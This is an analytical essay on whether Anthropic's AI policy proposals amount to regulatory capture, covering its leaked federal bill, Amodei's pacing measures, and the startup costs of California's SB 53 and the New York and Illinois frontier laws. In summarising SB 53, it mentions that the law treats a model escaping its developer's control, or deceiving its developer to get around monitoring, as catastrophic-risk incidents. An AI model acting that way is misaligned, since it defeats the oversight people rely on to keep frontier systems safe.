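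The draft let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the models. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

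Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's version much weaker. It set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and it arguably made stopping a dangerous model harder than it was under existing law. Hashim thought the draft read as though Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

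Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill on X in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices wanted to see Anthropic's framework in legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that a court should be able to act quickly, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. On preemption, he said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit other regulation. He promised to revise that part so that states kept an important role, for example in setting standards for evaluators.

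Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with ordinary workplace and chemical hazards because some AI accidents might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. The Trump administration had in effect already done this to Anthropic in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz thought that episode had been handled terribly, but he also thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests first.

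That history gives Anthropic a clear self-interest in having a judge review government action against it. Anthropic also has a respectable reason to want this, since an administration that can withdraw a model without a hearing can use that power against a company it dislikes. Cimino said the draft left export controls and other national security powers unchanged, so it might not have prevented a repeat.

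The backlash weakens Sacks's version of the charge. A company trying to burden its rivals with compliance costs would want demanding tests, licensed evaluators and a regulator that can easily say no. Anthropic's draft had cheap evaluators and a regulator that needed a court's permission. It would also have removed some of the state rules Sacks had complained about. A start-up would have found this bill easier to comply with than the FRONTIER Act.

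But a weak bill doesn't prove good motives. Corrosive capture looks similar, with a company accepting regulation in principle and then softening the parts that could hurt it. The most damaging comparison is with Anthropic's own June essay, in which Amodei had publicly asked for private evaluators that the government would authorise and inspect, and for a power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. The text his company circulated privately let evaluators certify themselves and required the risk to be imminent. Cimino's explanation, that Anthropic was looking for something Congress might pass, is plausible for the preemption clause but less convincing for the evaluators, because the FRONTIER Act was stricter and already had support from both parties.

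Amodei said on 7 December 2026 that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the draft is little evidence of his personal intentions, but it still shows what Anthropic's lobbyists thought the company wanted.

### The five measures of November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his strictest proposals so far in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

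Developers would have to assess a frontier model when its training or internal use began, since a model can escape or be stolen before anyone sells it. The government, or testers it licensed, could block training as well as release. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one, and Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. An agency could also stop a model whose capabilities had passed a set level without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. Parekh explains that Amodei preferred capability levels because they reward developers for making models safer.

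Parekh described the combined effect as close to a "license to train". Stigler would have seen a licence as the purest form of control over entry. The measures would not affect an ordinary start-up, but a company trying to join the leaders would need an agency's consent to build its product, and some of that agency's advisers would have spent years working at the existing companies. Even if Anthropic's proposal is honest, the industry would therefore have a much greater opportunity to take over its regulator later than it had under the disclosure rules of 2025.

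The evidence about intent mostly counted against regulatory capture. Amodei now wanted federal law to be a floor that states could build on in most areas, which reversed the emphasis of the leaked draft. He also opposed any weakening of liability, writing that obeying the law "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies that write their own regulation often ask for this protection, and Anthropic would have gained a lot from it because it had more customers than most of its rivals. Politics as well as principle may have contributed to the change on state law. As Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the essay appeared after elections that gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. A company that expected a stricter Congress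 would have had reason to drop an unpopular draft.

Anthropic also restricted itself before any law required it to, though less strictly than under the rules it proposed for everyone. It promised not to use a frontier-advancing model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the proposed legal waiting period. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Even a short delay is some evidence against capture, though, because the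 leaders in the race are often only months apart and Anthropic gave up time that its competitors could keep.

Those competitors did not support the law. On the same day, according to Parekh, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on superintelligence in an essay but named no enforcer or waiting period. If the five measures favored the established companies, OpenAI should have been eager for them to pass. Conservatives were not enthusiastic either. Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (National Review, 2026) that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

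Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, but on 30 November they rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. The headline of Nitzberg (2026), *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, pairs the rise with the CEO's proposals. If shareholders expected the rules to hurt Anthropic, the price should have fallen. But the proposals were made in an essay and were far from becoming law, and one morning's trading can't show how much of the rise was due to them.

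The case for capture grew stronger in one respect as the proposals grew stricter, because a licence can exclude competitors in a way that a duty to publish cannot. But the stricter proposals were not stronger evidence that Anthropic intended capture. Anthropic looked most self-interested when it quietly asked for less regulation in the draft bill, whereas Sacks had accused it of wanting too much.

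## Would the rules Anthropic backed hurt startups?

Amodei answered the concern about startups mainly by pointing to the revenue threshold in SB 53, but the text of the law only partly supports him. Nearly all startups fall outside SB 53, but some of its requirements apply to any startup that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue.

### Who must do what under SB 53

The enacted text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". The law places no obligations on a company that has done neither, however big it is.

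A company that already counts as a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The total includes revenue from any line of business and from any company under common control, so a large company cannot avoid the extra duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline |
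|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report on each new model, with contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer | By the model's release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Every frontier developer | 15 days after discovery |
| Alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone | Every frontier developer | 24 hours after discovery |
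| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | At all times |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and tell them their rights | Every frontier developer | At all times |
| Publish a safety framework covering ten topics, and follow it | Large frontier developers | Yearly review, with changes published within 30 days |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the report on each model | Large frontier developers | By the model's release |
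| Send the state a confidential summary of risks from models used internally | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers | Large frontier developers | Monthly updates to whoever made the report |

SB 53's damage thresholds for catastrophic risk are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic later copied these thresholds into its draft federal bill. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Most critical safety incidents involve actual death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most developers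 should rarely have anything to report.

Amodei wrote that the law "is written to exempt any company with an annual gross revenue below $500M". That overstates the exemption, because a small frontier developer still has the first five duties in the table. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the model reports are compulsory for all frontier developers, not only those above $500 million. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made the same mistake as Amodei by describing the law as limited to companies above the revenue threshold, although it also mentioned the basic information that frontier developers must publish.

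The mistake matters little in practice, because California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation only from large frontier developers. A small laboratory that failed to publish its report would break the law but not face that penalty. An employee it punished for reporting a danger could still sue and win, and the court could make the laboratory pay the employee's legal fees.

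The law became easier on smaller companies shortly before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that the bill's backers made to satisfy opponents. The backers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Amodei claimed that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, but the $500 million threshold, which protects today's mid-sized companies, was a concession to opponents.

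### What does it cost to reach 10²⁶ operations?

The computing threshold keeps most startups out because reaching it is expensive. The cost depends on how fast a chip works, how much of that speed the developer can use, and what an hour on the chip costs. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 for common training arithmetic. Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so assume 40% utilisation. The calculation is then:

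10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $2.50 an hour, that comes to about $174 million. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 chips running day and night. Other plausible assumptions change the answer considerably.

| Assumptions | Operations per second at full speed | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
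| Poorly used older chips | 10¹⁵ | 30% | $3.00 | $278 million |
| Well-used older chips | 10¹⁵ | 40% | $2.50 | $174 million |
| Newer chips using less precise arithmetic | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 35% | $4.00 | $79 million |

The last row is cheaper partly because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, and all operations count the same under the law, regardless of precision. The figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, so a company that trains such a model needs a good deal more money than the table shows.

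SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, initially covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, began with the same two tests, but legislators later adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

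Without the cost test, SB 53 could cover more startups as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a $174 million training run would cost about $43 million after four years. The old test would have exempted a model that cheap, but SB 53 would still cover it. The law firm Orrick similarly predicted in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over the computing threshold. Developers below the revenue threshold would still avoid the heavier duties.

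### Four companies under the law

The companies below are invented, and the training costs use the $174 million estimate.

| Company | Its own training | Last year's revenue | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app company that buys access to Claude | None | $80 million | No duties |
| A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model | 10²³ operations, about $174,000 | $15 million | Probably no duties, though the text is unclear |
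| A well-funded new laboratory | 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about $350 million | $20 million | The five lighter duties |
| An established developer | 2 × 10²⁶ operations, about $350 million | $510 million | All nine duties, with penalties |

The app company is typical of the startups Amodei described as Anthropic's customers. It could grow to $5 billion in revenue and still have no obligations, because Anthropic trained the model. The same is true in Illinois, which passed its own frontier AI law in 2026. The law firm Thompson Coburn told clients in *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state's law does not cover the kind of AI tools most companies make or adapt for themselves.

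The new laboratory is the sort of startup that might one day take business from Anthropic. Its lighter duties cost little. The model report covers facts that most companies put on a product page anyway, and an ordinary system card satisfies the requirement. If a lawyer and an engineer together spent 100 hours on the report at $500 an hour, it would cost $50,000, or about 0.01% of the training bill. The laboratory would also need someone who knew when and where to report an incident.

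It could keep this status for some time while growing fast, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If its revenue rose from $20 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

The established developer has the strongest complaint. SB 53 gives it no grace period after it crosses the revenue threshold, and it must do the same kinds of paperwork as Google despite having far less revenue. Suppose the extra duties occupy ten employees who cost $400,000 each, or $4 million a year. If the company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it needs another $20 million in sales to cover that. A developer with revenue between $500 million and $520 million would make more money by staying just under the threshold. This does distort incentives, but only within a narrow range of revenue, which a company that doubles its revenue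 every year would probably skip.

### Fine-tuning and Chinese open-weight models

Many startups fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning they train it a little further on their own data. Whether the law applies to them depends on whether it counts only the computing they used for fine-tuning or also the computing used to train the original model.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thought SB 53 seemed to add the computation used to fine-tune a model to the computation used to train it originally. The law's definition of a frontier model counts both "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning. If a startup takes a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²³ of its own, the total is over the threshold, although the startup contributed less than a thousandth of it. On this reading, the startup becomes a frontier developer by spending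 about $174,000.

Curl gave the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might count as a frontier developer, and its revenue would subject it to the full set of duties. Airbnb might not even know that it qualified, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much computing it used to train Qwen. But Curl warned that if officials counted only a company's own computing, application developers such as Cursor could offer nearly the best models available with little oversight.

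Another clause in the text favours the startup by defining a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A startup that added 10²³ operations has used only a thousandth of that amount. The reading that exempts the startup is probably the better one, since the legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But until a court or the legislature settles the question, a cautious founder may have to pay a lawyer for an opinion.

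Curl suggested counting all the computing but limiting the law to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. That would cover Google and exclude Airbnb. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

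A startup that releases its own open-weight model has a different worry, which is that it could be held responsible when strangers modify the model in dangerous ways. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, argued that the law appeared to do this and proposed one sentence to rule it out. The enacted text doesn't include such a sentence, but it requires a report when a modified version is released, which suggests that whoever releases that version must publish the report. The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a startup doesn't have to track every copy of its model.

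New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, addressed the same problem when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Under her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer could explain the limits of what it knew when reporting an incident with a model that an outsider had modified.

In July 2026 Sacks argued that restricting Chinese open-weight models would hurt American startups, and he had a good point about the cost. A startup that builds on a free model doesn't have to pay to train its own or depend on companies like Anthropic, which compete with some of their customers. Without Chinese models, it would have fewer options and might have to pay more.

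But SB 53 does not stop anyone from using a Chinese model. If Alibaba were a large frontier developer and ignored the law, California could seek penalties from Alibaba, not from the startup that downloaded its model.

New York and Illinois drafted their laws less carefully. Both bar large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the clauses that set the $1,000-a-day fine apply to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, and neither law defines "large frontier model." Under a literal reading, a startup running a big Chinese model on its own servers could owe $365,000 a year because the Chinese developer had not filed. A court would probably reject that reading because only large developers have to file, but the states could easily clarify the wording.

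Anthropic's later federal proposals come closer to what Sacks feared. If a Chinese company refused the outside testing that Amodei proposed in June 2026 and the government blocked its model, American startups would lose a supplier. Amodei has said he wants to leave room for open models, so the effect would depend on where Congress set the threshold and how it treated models that nobody had submitted for testing.

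### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois followed California's design closely. The table draws on the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and on SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
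| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Registration and fees for large developers | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

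As in California, only large frontier developers face the penalties in the last row. New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

The New York legislature had first passed a harsher bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law.

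The 72-hour deadline is the main difference for a small laboratory. Fifteen days might give a team of thirty people time to investigate an incident and hire a lawyer. With three days, the team would have to report while it was still investigating, although both states accept corrections later.

Illinois's audit requirement applies only to large developers. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements and followed its own safety framework, and may see unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A company that passes $500 million after the start of 2028 gets 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

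Fees could take a larger share of revenue from companies just above the threshold. New York and Illinois both divide the cost of running the scheme among large developers in "pro rata" shares, without stating whether the shares depend on revenue. If New York's office cost $10 million a year and eight companies split it equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That is about 0.25% of revenue for the developer with $510 million, and almost nothing for one with $400 billion. Basing the shares on revenue would remove this problem.

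### The case for the startups

The startups' best arguments are about how the law could change. In SB 53's opening section, the legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Founders therefore have good reason to doubt that the exemption is permanent.

New York's regulator can act sooner because it can add reporting or publication requirements without a new vote by the legislature. That power is not limited to large developers, though the regulator cannot change the revenue threshold.

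Changes so far have both eased and tightened the rules. California raised its revenue threshold and New York cut its penalties, but Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, noted that a bipartisan draft of a "Great American AI Act" in Congress would require audits by federally licensed organisations, and that Virginia had ordered a study of a similar scheme. An investor deciding whether to fund a laboratory for ten years has to consider possible future laws as well as today's. The exemption is also less valuable to investors than it looks, because they back a laboratory in the hope that its revenue will pass $500 million.

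That is a fair reason for caution, but the duties now in force cost too little to explain much reluctance to invest. A laboratory that can raise $350 million to train a model should be able to afford $4 million a year in compliance costs once it has $500 million in revenue. Licensing delays could do far more damage, so investors who fear the next law have more reason to worry about Anthropic's 2026 federal proposals than about SB 53.

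Startups with no duties under the laws could still take on obligations through contracts. A large developer that has 72 hours to report an incident may require its customers to tell it about problems within a day. A bank may ask a small supplier for the same safety documents it gets from Anthropic. Airia (2026) predicted that compliance obligations "will flow downstream through contracts and procurement", but it sells AI compliance tools and benefits if customers believe this. None of the three laws requires such contracts, and the incidents the laws cover are so extreme that a customer would rarely have one to report. Startups are more likely to be burdened by cautious buyers asking for documents.

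Sacks's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that Illinois had followed "the same structural template" as the other two states with frontier laws, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) agreed that the act generally tracks theirs. A small laboratory can publish one model report for all three states and treat every incident as if the deadline were 72 hours. All three laws also provide for a developer to meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. California and Illinois bar their cities from writing their own frontier rules.

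If all fifty states copied California's lighter duties, a small laboratory would need one web page and a list of fifty places to report an incident. The burden would rise sharply if states stopped copying one another. For example, if one large state lowered the revenue threshold to $50 million, a small laboratory with customers there could face the heavier duties even if no other state imposed them. Even without a lower threshold, large developers would have more work if several states demanded separate audits. The risk of a patchwork is a good reason to want one national standard, which Anthropic says it wants too, but it does not show that the three existing laws are seriously harming startups.

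Business groups opposed SB 53, but their written objections did not defend small developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet told legislators in a joint letter that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The expert group the governor appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had made the same criticism of thresholds based on company size.

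This is a sound argument about safety. But if legislators had acted on it by removing the revenue threshold, the new laboratory with $20 million in revenue would have had the same duties as Google. Like Amodei, the groups also overlooked the duties that SB 53 already placed on smaller frontier developers. They wrote that the bill covered models above the computing threshold only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue.

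Some of their other requests would have helped a company that had just crossed the threshold. They wanted 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a penalty, and more flexibility when 15 days was too short to establish the facts. They also complained of a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error, although that is the maximum, and the fine depends on how serious the violation is. The passages of their letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted contain no estimate of what compliance would cost.

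In its letter supporting the bill, which the committee also reprinted, Anthropic argued that smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". It also wrote that without the law, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. Anthropic therefore expected SB 53 to affect its competitors, but the ones it named were Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which it said had already adopted similar practices.

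A few small technology companies also registered their support, including Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. They were few and self-selected, so their support doesn't show what startups in general think.

### How would harm to startups show up?

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but California's first reports on it are not due until 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary of safety incidents and the attorney general must publish one about whistleblowers. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These reports will contain anonymised totals, which may show how often developers report problems but not what the laws cost a startup.

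Companies leaving California would be weak evidence that the rules hurt startups. SB 53 contains no exemption for developers based elsewhere, and New York's law covers models that merely operate in the state, so a company that moved to Texas would gain little if it kept its customers. Total investment in startups is not a much better measure, because enthusiasm for AI could easily raise investment enough to hide the effect of a few extra duties.

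If the law discouraged growth, an unusual number of developers would stay just below its thresholds, either by stopping training just short of 10²⁶ operations or by reporting revenue just under $500 million. Such clustering would be stronger evidence, but even this test will take years because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

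## Did Anthropic cause the wave of state AI laws?

When Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" in October 2025, states had enacted roughly a hundred AI laws that year, and Anthropic had publicly endorsed one of them. It has since done far more in state capitals. Amodei described Anthropic's state policy work in a long post on X in early December 2026. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), contains a full translation of the post. Some of the work he described predates Sacks's accusation.

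### What the states passed

Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) figures reported by Governing. The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill. The NCSL tracked 1,033 bills, according to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025). *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number that became law at roughly 100. The counts in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* are higher, at 1,208 bills and 144 laws, because the company also includes subjects such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles.

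MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorted the 136 laws that states had enacted by 21 November.

| Type of law | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on deepfakes | 65 | 48% |
| No duties for anyone, such as setting up a study group | 26 | 19% |
| Duties on government agencies that use AI | 19 | 14% |
| Narrow duties on businesses that use AI, often in health care | 15 | 11% |
| Narrow duties on developers, about chatbots or AI posing as a health professional | 6 | 4% |
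| Broad duties on developers, including SB 53 | 4 | 3% |
| Broad duties on businesses that use AI | 1 | 1% |

SB 53 was the only frontier safety law among them. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, making two of MultiState's final 144, or 1.4%. None of the laws that placed duties on private companies was about hiring, although employment bills were common. Gluck and colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, studied 210 bills that mattered to industry. They classed 9.6% as dealing with employment, 2.9% with frontier or similar models, and 5.4% with AI safety more generally. Even if Anthropic had inspired every bill in the last two groups, that would be about one in twelve of the bills studied.

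These percentages are a little unfair to Sacks, because they count laws like bans on sexual deepfakes, which cost most AI startups nothing. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* found that only 28 of the year's laws placed duties on private companies. The two frontier laws are 7% of those 28, and as of November SB 53 was one of four laws with broad duties on developers. So Anthropic had backed one of the few laws that AI developers had most reason to care about, but it had no visible part in the other three, one of which came from a Republican in Texas.

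The growth in state laws also began before Anthropic had endorsed any of them. States enacted 99 of about 635 AI bills in 2024. PYMNTS reported that Chelsea Canada, who follows technology policy at the National Conference of State Legislatures, named inaction in Congress as a key reason. She compared AI to data privacy, where many states had also passed their own laws without a federal one. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems is a good test of Sacks's claim, since he had singled out that state along with California. Amodei's December account names seven states where Anthropic worked on legislation, and Colorado is not among them.

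The pattern continued in 2026, when legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, were the most common subject, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. Only a handful of states considered frontier safety bills.

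Engine, which advocates for startups, thinks their main problem is inconsistency between states' laws rather than any single rule. If that is right, Anthropic contributed little to the problem, because it supported few of those laws.

### SB 1047

Anthropic's first large effort on state legislation weakened a bill, California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in 2024. Its official sponsors (in California, outside groups that promote a bill) included Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. One version, as described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to review developers' yearly certifications. By the summer, amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would also have required outside audits starting in 2028.

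In July Anthropic wrote that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form", though it considered the bill's core aims worthy. It wanted California to focus on holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes" instead of prescribing precautions in advance. Some people who worry about AI risk disliked this, because a penalty after a catastrophe may come too late. One reader of *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the passage "particularly concerning".

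Legislators accepted many of the company's amendments and rejected many others. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Anthropic's competitors were less supportive. Google and Meta had sent Wiener their concerns, and OpenAI wanted to leave regulation to the federal government, according to ThePrint. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

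The letter showed little of Amodei's work on the bill. In his December 2026 post, he wrote that he had spent many hours a day on it for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with Wiener's team, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, and called the governor to repeat Anthropic's position. He wrote that one investor sent him a mafia-style threat demanding that Anthropic oppose the bill outright.

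During those weeks Amodei also read about regulatory capture. He concluded that it happens in some industries but that critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes almost no sense. He is hardly a neutral judge of that, but his account shows that he was familiar with the accusation more than a year before Sacks made it. That makes it odder that he never addressed it in his 2025 statement.

Amodei believed that Governor Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral about it, and Anthropic was not yet large. He therefore presents the amendments as an attempt to save the bill. Newsom vetoed the amended version, and nobody can tell whether an even weaker one would have survived. A legislator had written the bill and advocacy groups had promoted it before Anthropic asked for changes, and most of those changes would have reduced the burden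 on developers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a different approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. Encode was again a sponsor. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) took it up in July. Anthropic did not endorse the bill until 8 September.

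Anthropic said it preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. It also suggested that California later require developers to give more detail about their safety tests and let regulators update the rules as the technology changes.

Amodei has since said that Anthropic did more than endorse the bill. By his account, it had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53, and Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. If so, Anthropic helped shape the law from an early stage, and its 2025 statement mentioned only one part of this work, an early version of the exemption for smaller companies. But Anthropic can take only limited credit or blame for the law if its support was not enough to pass the bill without a second large company dropping its opposition.

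Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was the main author of the RAISE Act. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark wrote on X that Anthropic had not taken a position, and he worried that the bill was broad enough to be a risk for smaller companies. Amodei's December post does not mention New York. Anthropic's response to the bill fits poorly with Sacks's theory, because the RAISE Act was the other major frontier bill of 2025, and Anthropic's public contribution was to raise the concern about small firms that Sacks accused it of ignoring.

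### Trump's order against state laws

The White House tried to slow state AI lawmaking with Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025. A photograph in Levy (2026), *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, shows Sacks at the Oval Office signing with Ted Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, much as Cruz's version of the moratorium would have done. Sacks and Michael Kratsios were to draft recommendations for a federal law that would override state laws, except those on child safety or data centre infrastructure. The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026, according to the notes to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?*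 (2026).

The order may have discouraged some states, but it did not stop the wave. Brennen counted 109 laws by 1 July 2026, only 10% fewer than the 121 at the same point in 2025. The number of states that had enacted any fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Part of that drop is unrelated to Trump, since four states, including Texas, hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years.

There is no clear sign that the threat to broadband money deterred the states with the most to lose. States that had passed AI laws had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, against $921 million for those that had not. But Brennen calculated that once California passed an AI law, which it has since done, the averages would be $874 million and $780 million. He also found no clear party pattern, as 61% of states under full Republican control had passed AI laws, compared with 69% of those under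 full Democratic control.

He saw a stronger sign of influence in the laws' subjects. States moved towards child safety and data centres, which the order had marked as safe, although he thought both would have attracted attention anyway. Levy's report for the Associated Press offers another reason for narrower bills: governors had already vetoed or blocked broader ones as too hard on the industry.

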